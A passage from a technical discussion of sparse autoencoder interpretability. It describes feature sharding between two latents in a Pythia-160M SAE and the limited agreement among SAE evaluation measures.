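Even this pair does not detect every fault. Zhang and Wang describe feature sharding, in which several latents write nearly the same direction but are active in different contexts. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "its" and "whose". They were rarely active together, but their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74. At positions where neither latent was active, adding either direction to the activations had almost the same effect on the model's output (cosine similarity 0.94). Each latent could have an accurate explanation, and sharding need not harm reconstruction, raise L0 or produce dead latents. A researcher who read the two explanations would still count two features, although the model's later layers may respond to both directions as one feature.

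Comparing decoder directions would reveal this case, but a dictionary of random directions would also pass that check. Agreement among measures offers little guidance when choosing between similar SAEs. In Chanin's audit, the average rank correlation between informative measures was 0.44 for very different SAEs and 0.08 for the similar Matryoshka variants. Tests in which a language model reads short passages, such as detection, intruder detection and DAME, can also all fail on the same latent if it depends on text outside the passage.
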